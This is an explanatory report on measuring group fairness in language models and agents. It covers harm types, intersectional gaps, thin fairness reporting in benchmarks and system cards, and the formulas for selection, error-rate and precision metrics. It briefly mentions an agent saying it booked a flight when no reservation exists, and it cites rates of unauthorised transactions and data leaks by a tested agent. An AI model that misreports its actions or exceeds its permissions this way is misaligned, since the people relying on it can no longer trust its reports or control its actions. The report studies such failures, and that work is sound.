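# Measuring Group Fairness in Tests of Language Models and AI Agents

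## What group fairness means when the system is a language model or an agent

Measuring group fairness means testing whether an AI system treats or serves some groups of people worse than others. A group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as race, sex, age band, dialect or language. Researchers developed many of the ideas on systems that make one prediction at a time, such as a credit score or the gender of a face in a photograph. This report covers language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps, usually by calling tools. Masterman, Sawtell and colleagues (2024), in *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures*, count any function the model can call as a tool, for instance one that reads a document or sends an email.

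Suppose a retailer uses the same agent for two jobs. In the personnel office, it reads and scores each job application and decides who gets an interview. On the shop's website, it handles returns. The applicants are the subjects of the agent's decisions, and most of them will never interact with it directly. The customers are its users, and they care whether it processes their returns correctly.

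In the personnel office, unequal treatment would show up as different decisions on two applications with the same work history but different names, with the same group favored across many such pairs. It is harder to see when scores differ between groups but the decisions still match. Because this may happen, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, collects a quality score from 0 to 100 as well as a yes or no from the model. If the retailer later raised its pass mark, the group with lower scores could be rejected more often.

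*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a ready-made example for the returns desk. It simulates a shop with a database of orders, a written policy and a second language model that plays the customer. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell her what each option would save and then carry out the better one. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with the bottle returned and nothing else changed, and if its messages include both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

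Customers are not competing for anything here. Unequal treatment would mean that the agent fails at this task more often for customers who write in another dialect or a second language than for those who write in standard American English. It might exchange the chair when the customer wanted the refund, leave out one of the amounts, or need twelve messages to settle what takes four with other customers.

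### The vocabulary of a test

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that different systems can be given the same test. A run is an agent's complete attempt at one task, including every message and tool call. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this a "trial". It distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of affairs afterwards. For example, an agent can say that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

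The guide also points out that testing an agent means testing both the model and the software that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Any gap between groups is therefore a property of the two combined. If the retailer's order lookup rejected surnames with accents, customers with such names would get worse service however well the model understood them. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice between testing the whole system, which makes it easier to find the gaps that will hurt people, and testing a component, which makes it easier to find their cause.

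A protected attribute is one on which a decision-maker must not discriminate. For US employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's page *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. Other countries' lists differ; British law, for example, includes marriage and civil partnership. The American list does not name dialect or language separately, but someone testing the returns agent would probably want to compare them anyway, so a fairness test can include groups beyond those named in law.

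Deciding who belongs to a group is difficult. Barocas and colleagues stress that race and gender are categories constructed by people, that they vary with time and place, and that inferring them from appearance risks error and offence. A text-based agent cannot see what people look like, so unless someone states the attribute, it can respond only to hints such as a first name, a turn of phrase or a club on a CV. The tester has to decide which of these hints should represent the group.

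Deleting the attribute from the data also does little to help. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, they pay more, even though the insurer never recorded anyone's race. A screening agent sees many details that can act as similar proxies. If the retailer removes an applicant's name, the school, postcode and hobbies can still be linked to race.

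Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a test result separately for each group instead of only as an average. Barocas and colleagues show why this matters with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has a respectable average accuracy of 90%, but it is useless to everyone in group B. The practice predates AI. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be broken down by race, gender and age.

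### Three kinds of harm

The two jobs of the retailer's agent put people at risk of different harms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. Three of these types matter most for group fairness, and researchers already agreed fairly well on their names and meanings.

Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from some groups. The usual examples involve jobs, loans and housing. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, gives the example of a hiring system that favours men's résumés regardless of qualification.

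Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others. Shelby and colleagues divide it into alienation, extra labour and loss of the service. A customer who has to rephrase her refund request three times has done extra labour even if she gets the refund. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites worse performance by language models for speakers of non-standard dialects in tasks that range from translation to conversation.

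Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or omits a group. Shelby and colleagues' review includes the example of a language model that writes about women doctors as though doctors were men by default. Such writing does not directly deprive anyone of a job or a refund.

The types of harm overlap. If the returns agent misunderstands a customer and she gives up, the poor service costs her $54.04, which is an economic loss. If a screening agent reads second-language English badly, applicants lose interviews because of poor service. Shelby and colleagues say that a single system can cause several harms, and they advise against treating the categories as strictly separate. The distinction is still useful to a tester because it determines what to measure: decisions in favour of each group for allocative harm, tasks that the agent completes correctly for quality of service,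 and the content of the text for representational harm.

However, a tester can count only what the system does, which is different from the harm people suffer as a result. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for stereotypes and similar text. They draw on a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action to separate what a system does in producing a sentence from the sentence's effect on the world. The same caution seems right for the other two types. For example, a test can measure a lower invitation rate, but how much that rate hurts people depends on things outside the test, such as how many other employers use the same agent.

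A difference in performance between groups may not be unfair. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines fairness in a model's capabilities as performance that is equal "or justifiably different" across groups. A small shop that sells only in English may be justified in using an agent that handles Finnish badly, while a public benefits office might not be. Disaggregated results can establish that a difference exists, but people still have to argue about whether it is justified.

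### Group, individual and counterfactual fairness

Group fairness means that some statistic is roughly equal across groups, such as the share of applicants who get an interview or the share of returns that the agent completes correctly. Choosing the statistic is a separate problem, and there are several formal definitions to choose from. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, say the main attraction of group fairness is that a tester can in principle check it without making assumptions about the underlying population. But it doesn't guarantee anything to any particular person.

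Individual fairness requires treating people similarly when they are similar for the purpose at hand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, after showing that equal group rates can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. For example, a firm could interview equal shares of two groups but deliberately choose the weaker candidates from one. To apply individual fairness, someone has to supply a measure of how similar two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available was among the hardest parts of their framework.

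A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Kusner and colleagues assess this with a causal model, an explicit set of assumptions about what else in the person's life would have changed, such as the colour of their car. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the result depends on which alternative worlds the modeller chooses to consider. Morla and colleagues use a simpler method, swapping the name on an otherwise identical application, and do not claim that it offers the stronger guarantee of a causal model.

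### Intersectional groups

An intersectional group is one that two or more attributes define together, such as Black women over 55. A test can miss a large gap between such groups even when it reports every single attribute separately. Suppose the returns agent serves equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with these success rates:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
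| Black customers | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| White customers | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Both races | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The success rate is 70% for every group when results are reported by race or by sex alone. Yet returns fail 40% of the time for Black women and white men, and 20% of the time for Black men and white women. The equal success rates also depend on the test having equal numbers of customers in each of these four groups. With 50 Black women and 150 Black men, the success rate for Black customers would rise to 75% without any change in the agent.

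Kearns and colleagues give an extreme example of this pattern, a system that accepts all Black men and all white women and nobody else. Each race and each sex then has an acceptance rate of 50%. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and in their experiments standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. Barocas and colleagues point to a well-known case outside language, the Gender Shades study of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs. The software made errors more often on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. The study drew on the work of the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed that Black women's experiences differ from those of women overall or Black people overall.

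Checking every combination of attributes is impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten such attributes give 1,024 combinations, each containing few people. Kearns and colleagues also point out that if any set of people may count as a group, then so may the set of people the system got wrong, and every imperfect system is unfair to that group. The tester therefore has to say beforehand which combinations matter and why.

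### Why agents are harder to measure

A system that sorts applications in one pass gives the tester one output per person. The returns agent takes several steps for each customer. It asks for the order number, looks up the order, consults the policy, sets out the options, waits for an answer and changes the database. Anthropic warns that mistakes in such a sequence can spread and compound. If the agent misreads one unfamiliar phrase in the opening message, it may look up the wrong item, and the later steps can then be useless even if it carries them out competently. The tester therefore cannot tell from a gap in final success rates which step caused it. Success rates can also be equal even when some customers have to exchange extra messages or only some are asked for identification.

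Tool calls matter because the agent acts through them. Morla and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that a model could answer questions about demographic groups even-handedly and still treat those groups differently once its output becomes a decision. That possibility is reason enough to examine the refunds an agent issues as well as the politeness of its messages.

The customer is also part of the test. A tester can fix the whole input to a one-pass system, but in a conversation the customer's next message depends on what the agent has just written, so two people with the same request may be in quite different conversations by the third exchange. For example, one may volunteer her order number while the other waits for the agent to ask. Yao and colleagues want an agent to behave consistently across different kinds of users with the same request, which is close to asking for group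 fairness in service. This is worth testing because users differ, but those differences also make it hard to tell how much of a gap between groups comes from the agent.

An agent's results can vary between runs even when nothing about the user changes. In Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, the same instructions and database can lead to different outcomes because both language models choose their words partly at random. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software, examines two other sources of variation: ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan between runs.

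Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The difference matters for group fairness because predictable failures may affect the same people every time. If one group of customers tends to say "end my plan", that group gets worse service even when the agent has no information about who they are. If failures are random, a tester learns almost nothing from seeing one Black customer's return fail and one white customer's succeed, because the same two requests might have the opposite results tomorrow.

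## Why standard benchmarks rarely measure fairness

Very few published benchmarks for agents compare results between groups of people. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched about 1,300 papers to find out whether a government office could rely on existing benchmarks when choosing an agent. They argued that, besides the success rate, the office needs to know at least what the agent costs to run and how fairly it treats different groups. Only 1.9% of the papers reported any fairness metric and 20.7% reported cost. A single paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither.

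### How reliable the 1.9% figure is

Rystrøm and colleagues collected papers by searching for "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent", then used gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to answer a fixed set of questions about each one. To check its answers, they labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people labelling each paper, and refined their definitions over three rounds.

The two people disagreed about fairness more than about any other criterion. Their agreement was 47.8% on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect. Researchers conventionally look for at least 60%. Agreement between the model and the human labels was much higher, at 78.5%, probably because the comparison used only papers on which both people had given the same answer. The check also included very few papers with fairness metrics, about 9% of the sample of 54 according to the human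 labels, or five at most.

Rystrøm and colleagues include MAPS in their count, a benchmark that reports how well agents perform in 11 languages. Readers would disagree about whether that is a fairness result or a multilingual test. The count also includes benchmarks whose main subject is safety. The 1.9% figure could therefore be much too high or too low. But even if the true figure were three times as high, about 94% of the papers would have no fairness metric. Rystrøm and colleagues did not judge whether the metrics suited the task, so the share of papers with a useful one may be even lower.

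Most of the papers that measure fairness are only about fairness. Rystrøm and colleagues found just two that added a fairness measure to a benchmark with another main purpose. A retailer choosing an agent to handle returns will probably look for a customer service benchmark, which is unlikely to show which customers the agent serves badly.

### What developers report about their models

A company that adopts a model often relies on the developer's tests instead of running its own. Developers publish the results in a system card or model card, a document released with the model that describes it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored 186 such release reports and 248 later sources, the latter mostly by outside researchers.

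Each of the 186 release reports received 0 to 3 points on each of seven topics. A report got 0 if it did not mention the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. Two of the topics, bias and stereotypes and differences in performance between groups, bear directly on group fairness. Of the 186 reports, 125 had nothing on bias and 121 had nothing on performance differences. Sensitive content such as hate speech was covered somewhat more often, with 93 reports leaving it out.

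The averages varied widely between developers:

| Developer | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Performance differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

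Reuel and colleagues assessed only the reporting, so a high score means that the developer described its test well. The test may still be bad, and the model may still be unfair. Scores in the last column, for performance differences, probably also depend heavily on results by language. Mistral and Alibaba score almost nothing on bias but higher than OpenAI on performance differences, and the multilingual European model EuroLLM gets 3 for performance differences and 0 for bias.

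Outside researchers gave far more detail than developers, with an average of 2.64 against 0.77 across all seven topics. Part of this difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues built their sample. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a search for bias would have missed studies that ignored it, but they counted developers' release reports whether or not those mentioned bias. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models from the United States and China, so many smaller developers' models get little testing from anyone.

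Developers' reporting on bias became less detailed after 2022, then partly recovered. Its average score fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 for those released two years later, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. The average score for reporting on performance differences rose from 0.55 to 0.82 between the second and third quarters of 2025. The scores for that third quarter are weak evidence of improvement because they cover only 11 models, half as many as in the quarter before, so a few thorough reports could have lifted the averages.

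Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations of social impact often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned a lack of staff and of good tests. The sample was too small to represent the industry and included few people from smaller organisations or poorer countries, but their accounts help to explain the scores.

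### System cards in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. When a question gave too little information to answer, Mythos 5.1 always gave the correct response, that the answer could not be determined. When the question contained the answer, Mythos 5.1 was right 89.9% of the time, up from 84.1% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The card also reports a bias score, where zero means that errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.03% on questions with too little information and −0.91% on questions that contained the answer. The negative score means that the model was slightly less likely to give a correct answer when that answer fitted a stereotype.

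These figures pool questions about age, race, gender, disability, socioeconomic status and other attributes, so a reader cannot tell whether the wrong answers are spread evenly across these attributes or mostly concern one of them, such as disability. BBQ also tests what the model concludes about the people in a question, not how well it serves the person asking.

The card states that output quality varies by language and includes a section on multilingual tests. Its many agent tests cover misuse, resistance to hidden instructions, and success at work such as coding. The table of contents lists no agent test that compares groups of users. The card no longer covers Anthropic's newest models, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors on 9 November.

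OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down an agent's errors by type but doesn't report whether they depend on who gave the instructions. For an agent working in simulated offices, OpenAI gives separate rates for seven kinds of harmful outcome, including unauthorised transactions (6.8%) and data leaks (4.3%), and repeats the measurement with a policy that makes the agent ask for confirmation. The health results are overall scores, with no comparison between groups of patients. OpenAI does single out one group, users under 18, but it does so to check that the model follows the stricter rules it has set for teenagers.

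Google and Meta rank first and third for bias reporting in the table above, but Reuel and colleagues found that both had become less forthcoming. Meta described its bias tests in detail for three early models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2. For its latest release at the time of the study, in 2025, it mentioned them only vaguely. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern.

### Habit and the single score

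Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers do what is easiest, which is to follow the conventions of computer science and use whatever data is at hand. Their figures on cost support this, since about four in five papers leave it out even though it is easy to define and uncontroversial to report. They also cite earlier work in which over 80% of benchmarks reported only exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to the expected one. Leaderboards have to rank systems, which is simplest with one number. If one agent completes more returns overall and another serves second-language customers better, somebody has to decide which ranks higher.

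In 2022, researchers at Stanford University released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an early attempt to report more than one score per model. It scored models on seven measures, including fairness, across 16 core tasks wherever possible. To measure fairness, the researchers altered the test inputs, for example by rewriting them in a form closer to African American English or by swapping gendered words, and then measured accuracy again. This made fairness a routine part of the results, but HELM tested single responses, not agents.

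The Stanford team dropped the fairness column from its later, simpler leaderboards, HELM Lite in 2023 and HELM Capabilities in 2025, which rank models on how well they perform tasks. It moved demographic bias to a separate safety leaderboard, which uses BBQ to test for it. Readers can now look up which model is best at a task without seeing any results about group fairness.

Benchmark papers report cost about ten times as often as fairness, so habit cannot be the only reason they rarely report fairness. Something about fairness itself must also discourage researchers from measuring it.

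### Missing labels and disputed definitions

One obstacle is that testers often do not know who belongs to which group. A shop's records seldom include its customers' race, and asking for it raises legal and privacy problems, so gaps between groups are hard to measure in real conversations. This does not justify leaving fairness out of a benchmark with invented customers, because its writers can choose each customer's dialect and age. Results by language do not require personal data, which may be why developers who report nothing on bias still publish them.

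A harder problem is that people disagree about what to measure. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that equal performance may be the right aim when a system sorts résumés, whereas in medical diagnosis it may matter more that the system is good enough for every group. Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, found three overlapping meanings of fairness in just 18 studies of systems in which several agents work together. Some studies aimed to reduce stereotyping, others aimed to follow principles such as those in the EU's AI Act, and others focused on how responsibility and influence are shared among the agents.

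General-purpose models add to the difficulty because their developers cannot foresee every use. The same model may screen applicants for one customer and write poems for another. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends disclosure and testing rather than a fixed standard, such as a rule that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of every other group's. Developers would disclose what they know about the system's context and test it under different designs and inputs, so that people closer to the actual use can act on the results. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals" for it.

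This is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but a much weaker one for publishing nothing, because a benchmark can report success rates by group and let readers decide what difference they would accept. The dispute over definitions also doesn't explain why developers' reporting on bias lost most of its detail between 2022 and 2024, since fairness did not become harder to define in that period.

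### The risk of publishing a gap

A developer that publishes a gap it has found may face bad press or give its opponents evidence for a lawsuit. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report least where bad results would threaten their reputation or bring trouble with regulators, and they suggest legal protection for those who report in good faith. However, the most direct comment from their interviews was about environmental impact, on which companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" and so report nothing.

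One interviewee explained the neglect of bias slightly differently. According to the interviewee, companies worry about toxic output as part of managing corporate risk, but they associate bias and unequal performance less closely with their reputation, so they see little to gain from testing fairness and neglect it. A chatbot that produces a slur can be in the news within hours, but people may not notice that a returns agent fails Black customers slightly more often unless somebody compares thousands of conversations. Both explanations could be true of the same company.

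If fear of bad publicity were the main cause, universities should report more than companies, since they have less business to lose. The evidence is mixed. Academic developers scored 0.38 on bias, compared with 0.76 for companies, but 1.62 on performance differences, compared with 0.70 for companies. The sample included only eight academic models, some of them built to handle many languages, so this comparison is weak evidence. Still, the low score on bias suggests that removing the commercial risk would not be enough to make developers report on it.

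### Political pressure

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI", which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That November, Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had to deal with new procurement rules and that complaints about bias could become serious business risks.

These complaints were about political bias, and developers began to publish tests of it. Fox News reported that OpenAI had built an automated system to measure political bias in its models. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the system used 500 prompts and measured about 30% less bias in GPT-5. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". Anthropic's test gives a model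 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and checks whether it treats both equally well. Fortune gives the first results as 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 had reached 98.3% on a set of 1,350 pairs.

A test of political even-handedness compares how a model treats opinions. An agent that handles product returns could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still fail more often when a customer writes in a second language. If a company reports even-handedness results under "bias", a hurried reader may assume the company also tested for demographic gaps.

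Political pressure may have reduced demographic testing, but it is hard to say by how much. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay", which is direct testimony but from only one person. The order alone does not explain the timing. Developers' average for reporting on bias had already reached its low point of 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before Trump's re-election, and it rose in the quarter in which he signed the order. Anthropic was still publishing BBQ results 14 months after the order. Politics therefore seems more likely to have influenced which kind of bias developers emphasise than to have caused the original decline.

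### Tasks with no person in them

Many agent benchmarks involve no applicants or customers. In a typical coding benchmark, the agent reads a description of a bug and edits the program, and it succeeds if the program then passes a set of automatic checks. One could reasonably argue that such a benchmark needs no fairness score because it includes nobody the agent could treat unfairly. The same argument could apply to benchmarks in which agents analyse scientific data or break into test networks, both among Rystrøm and colleagues' examples.

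Some fairness results must be missing because the tasks involve no people. It is unclear how many, because Rystrøm and colleagues do not report separate figures for benchmarks that do involve people. But some benchmarks have a person in every task and still have no fairness score. In the simulated shop that Yao and colleagues built, every conversation has a customer, but the success rates combine all customers.

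The objection also leaves out the person who wrote the bug report. Suppose two of the retailer's employees notice that the website charges customers twice if they press the payment button twice. One reports that "customers are billed again when they click a second time". The other, who learned English as an adult, writes that "payment is making double if client push again". Both reports contain the same facts. If the agent fixes the bug more often after the first report, the second employee has a worse tool for the same job, and a benchmark with one wording per bug cannot detect this difference. The tester could add a second wording and keep the same automatic checks, but would need more runs.

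Yang-Smith and colleagues note that people without technical training now use AI coding tools too, and probably differ even more in how they describe a fault. Yang-Smith and colleagues also cite studies in which models wrote stereotypes into code comments, documentation and the names of parts of a program.

None of this shows that coding agents serve some groups worse. The 18 studies in Yang-Smith and colleagues' review are little help on that question. Seven examined gender, six race and four age, but the review's tally of attributes does not include language or dialect, the differences most likely to show in a bug report.

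The objection is strongest for benchmarks whose requests are not written in ordinary language. For instance, an agent that proves formal theorems may receive each theorem as a statement in the language of a proof-checking program. A tester could hardly rewrite that statement in another dialect.

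## Fairness metrics for decisions about people

Suppose the retailer's screening agent reads 1,000 applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. To check the agent's decisions, the retailer gives every applicant a trial shift, including the people the agent rejected. The trial shifts show that 250 people in group A and 150 in group B qualify for the job. In both groups, the agent selected 80% of the people who qualify and 10% of those who don't.

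A confusion matrix sorts decisions by what the system decided and what the correct answer was:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 200 | 120 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 50 | 30 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 25 | 35 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 225 | 315 |

Most fairness metrics for decisions come from dividing some of these counts by others. The choice of metric determines whether this agent looks perfectly even-handed or clearly unequal.

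### Selection rates

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision:

selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

The selection rate is 225/500, or 45%, for group A and 155/500, or 31%, for group B. Demographic parity means these rates are equal. The demographic parity difference is the highest rate minus the lowest, here 14 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate, here 31/45, or 0.69, for group B.

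These figures show who gets interviews. A tester can calculate them without knowing who is qualified, which is a great practical advantage because employers rarely find out whether the people they rejected could have done the job.

Selection rates do not measure the agent's mistakes. An agent that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.60, which is lower than the flawed agent's. According to Fairlearn, demographic parity is a sensible aim if the data misrepresent people, for instance because past managers undervalued some of them, or if the data are accurate but reflect an injustice. If neither is true, unequal selection rates may not be a sign of unfairness.

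Combining results from different jobs can also mislead. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely to get in than women. But women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. When researchers examined the 85 departments separately, they found a bias against women in only four and against men in six. A retailer that hires for both warehouses and head office should therefore compare selection rates within each job as well as overall.

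The same gap can look small as a difference and large as a ratio. In one experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the gap in callbacks as about 3.2 percentage points in favour of names typical of white applicants. Because employers called so few people back, those names received 50% more callbacks, which is an impact ratio of about 0.67. If employers had called back 90% of the applicants with those names, the same 3.2 points would have meant a ratio of 0.96.

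Fixed pass marks make this worse. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation for the auditing company's software, lists a difference of up to 10 percentage points as fair, and a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Selection rates of 3% and 1.5% pass on the difference but fail badly on the ratio. Rates of 50% and 40% pass on the ratio if the tester divides the smaller by the larger (0.8), but fail if the tester divides the larger by the smaller (1.25).

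### Error rates among the qualified and the unqualified

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the agent selects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects:

true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

Equal opportunity means that the true positive rates are equal across groups. Equalized odds means that the false positive rates are equal too. Both hold exactly in the example, where each group has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. A qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview in either group, which is probably what they care about most.

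Fairlearn recommends equal opportunity when an extra false positive does much less harm than a missed true positive. For example, interviewing an unsuitable candidate takes an hour of a manager's time, while a suitable candidate who isn't interviewed loses the chance of a job. Equal opportunity only compares how often qualified people are selected, so it would still hold if the agent selected 40% of the unqualified people in group A and 10% of those in group B. Equalized odds would fail because it also compares how often unqualified people are selected.

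Both metrics need a correct answer for selected and rejected applicants, or at least for a random sample of each. Most employers see only how the people they hired perform, so a tester often has to use a past manager's opinion as the correct answer. If that manager was biased, the metrics can hide the bias. Suppose 50 of the 350 people in group B whom the manager called unqualified were actually qualified, and the agent selected 10% of them, the same rate as for the rest of the 350. A tester using the manager's labels would report perfect equality, even though the agent selected 125 of the 200 people in group B who were actually qualified, or 62.5%, compared with 80% in group A.

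Averaging the two kinds of error causes other problems. The agent's overall accuracy is higher for group B (87%) than for group A (85%), but only because the agent judges unqualified people correctly more often than qualified ones, and group B has more unqualified people. Holistic AI also lists a metric that averages the gap in true positive rates with the gap in false positive rates. If one gap is 10 points in favour of group A and the other is 10 points in favour of group B, the average is zero. Fairlearn avoids this by reporting the larger of the two gaps.

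### What being selected says about a person

A hiring manager who receives the agent's shortlist wants to know how many of the people on it can do the job. Precision, also known as positive predictive value (PPV), measures this:

precision (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is 200/225, or 88.9%, for group A and 120/155, or 77.4%, for group B. Predictive parity requires equal precision, so it fails here. One in nine people shortlisted from group A is unqualified, compared with more than one in five from group B. A manager who notices this may become wary of everyone the agent recommends from group B, including the 120 who are qualified.

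Employers can check precision more easily than true positive rates because they only need to know whether the people they selected were qualified. But predictive parity can hold even when an agent is very unfair. If the agent selected only 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people from group B, precision would be 88.9% in both groups, yet 110 of the 150 qualified people in group B would get no interview. Predictive parity can also fail when the agent applies the same standard to everyone, as in the original example, because fewer people in one group qualify.

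Calibration within groups extends the idea from a yes or no to a score. If an agent scores applicants from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to qualify, calibration means that about 70% of the people who score 70 do qualify, in each group separately, and likewise for every other score:

share qualified among people in group g with score s = s

A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, which matters when managers set their own pass marks. Checking this requires knowing the correct answers for people with low scores as well as high ones, and having enough people at each score.

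An agent can be perfectly calibrated without using any information about individual applicants except their group. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and the agent gives everyone in group A a score of 50 and everyone in group B a score of 30. These scores are calibrated, but with a pass mark of 40, the retailer would interview all of group A and none of group B.

### Why the metrics conflict

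The base rate, p, is the share of a group that qualifies, here 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. A group's selection rate combines the qualified and unqualified people whom the agent selects:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

difference in selection rates = (p of A − p of B) × (TPR − FPR)

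In the example, the difference in selection rates is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points. It can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means the agent selects qualified and unqualified people equally often and does no better than random selection. The difference grows as the agent becomes more accurate, up to the 20-point difference between the base rates.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described the conflict between error rates and predictive parity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Take a group of N people. The agent selects N × p × TPR qualified people. By the definition of precision, it selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for each of them. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate:

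FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, p/(1 − p) is 1 and (1 − PPV)/PPV is 25/200, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 10%. For group B, p/(1 − p) is 3/7 and (1 − PPV)/PPV is 35/120. Their product is also 0.125, and multiplying it by 0.8 again gives a false positive rate of 10%.

Suppose the retailer wants the same precision in group B as in group A, while still selecting 80% of the qualified people. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 3/7 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 4.3%. The agent could select only 15 unqualified people from group B, down from 35. An unqualified person in group A would be more than twice as likely to get an interview as one in group B. The selection rate for group B would fall to 27% and the impact ratio to 0.60, so predictive parity would move the agent further from demographic parity.

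Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk label. The company behind the score replied that a given label predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

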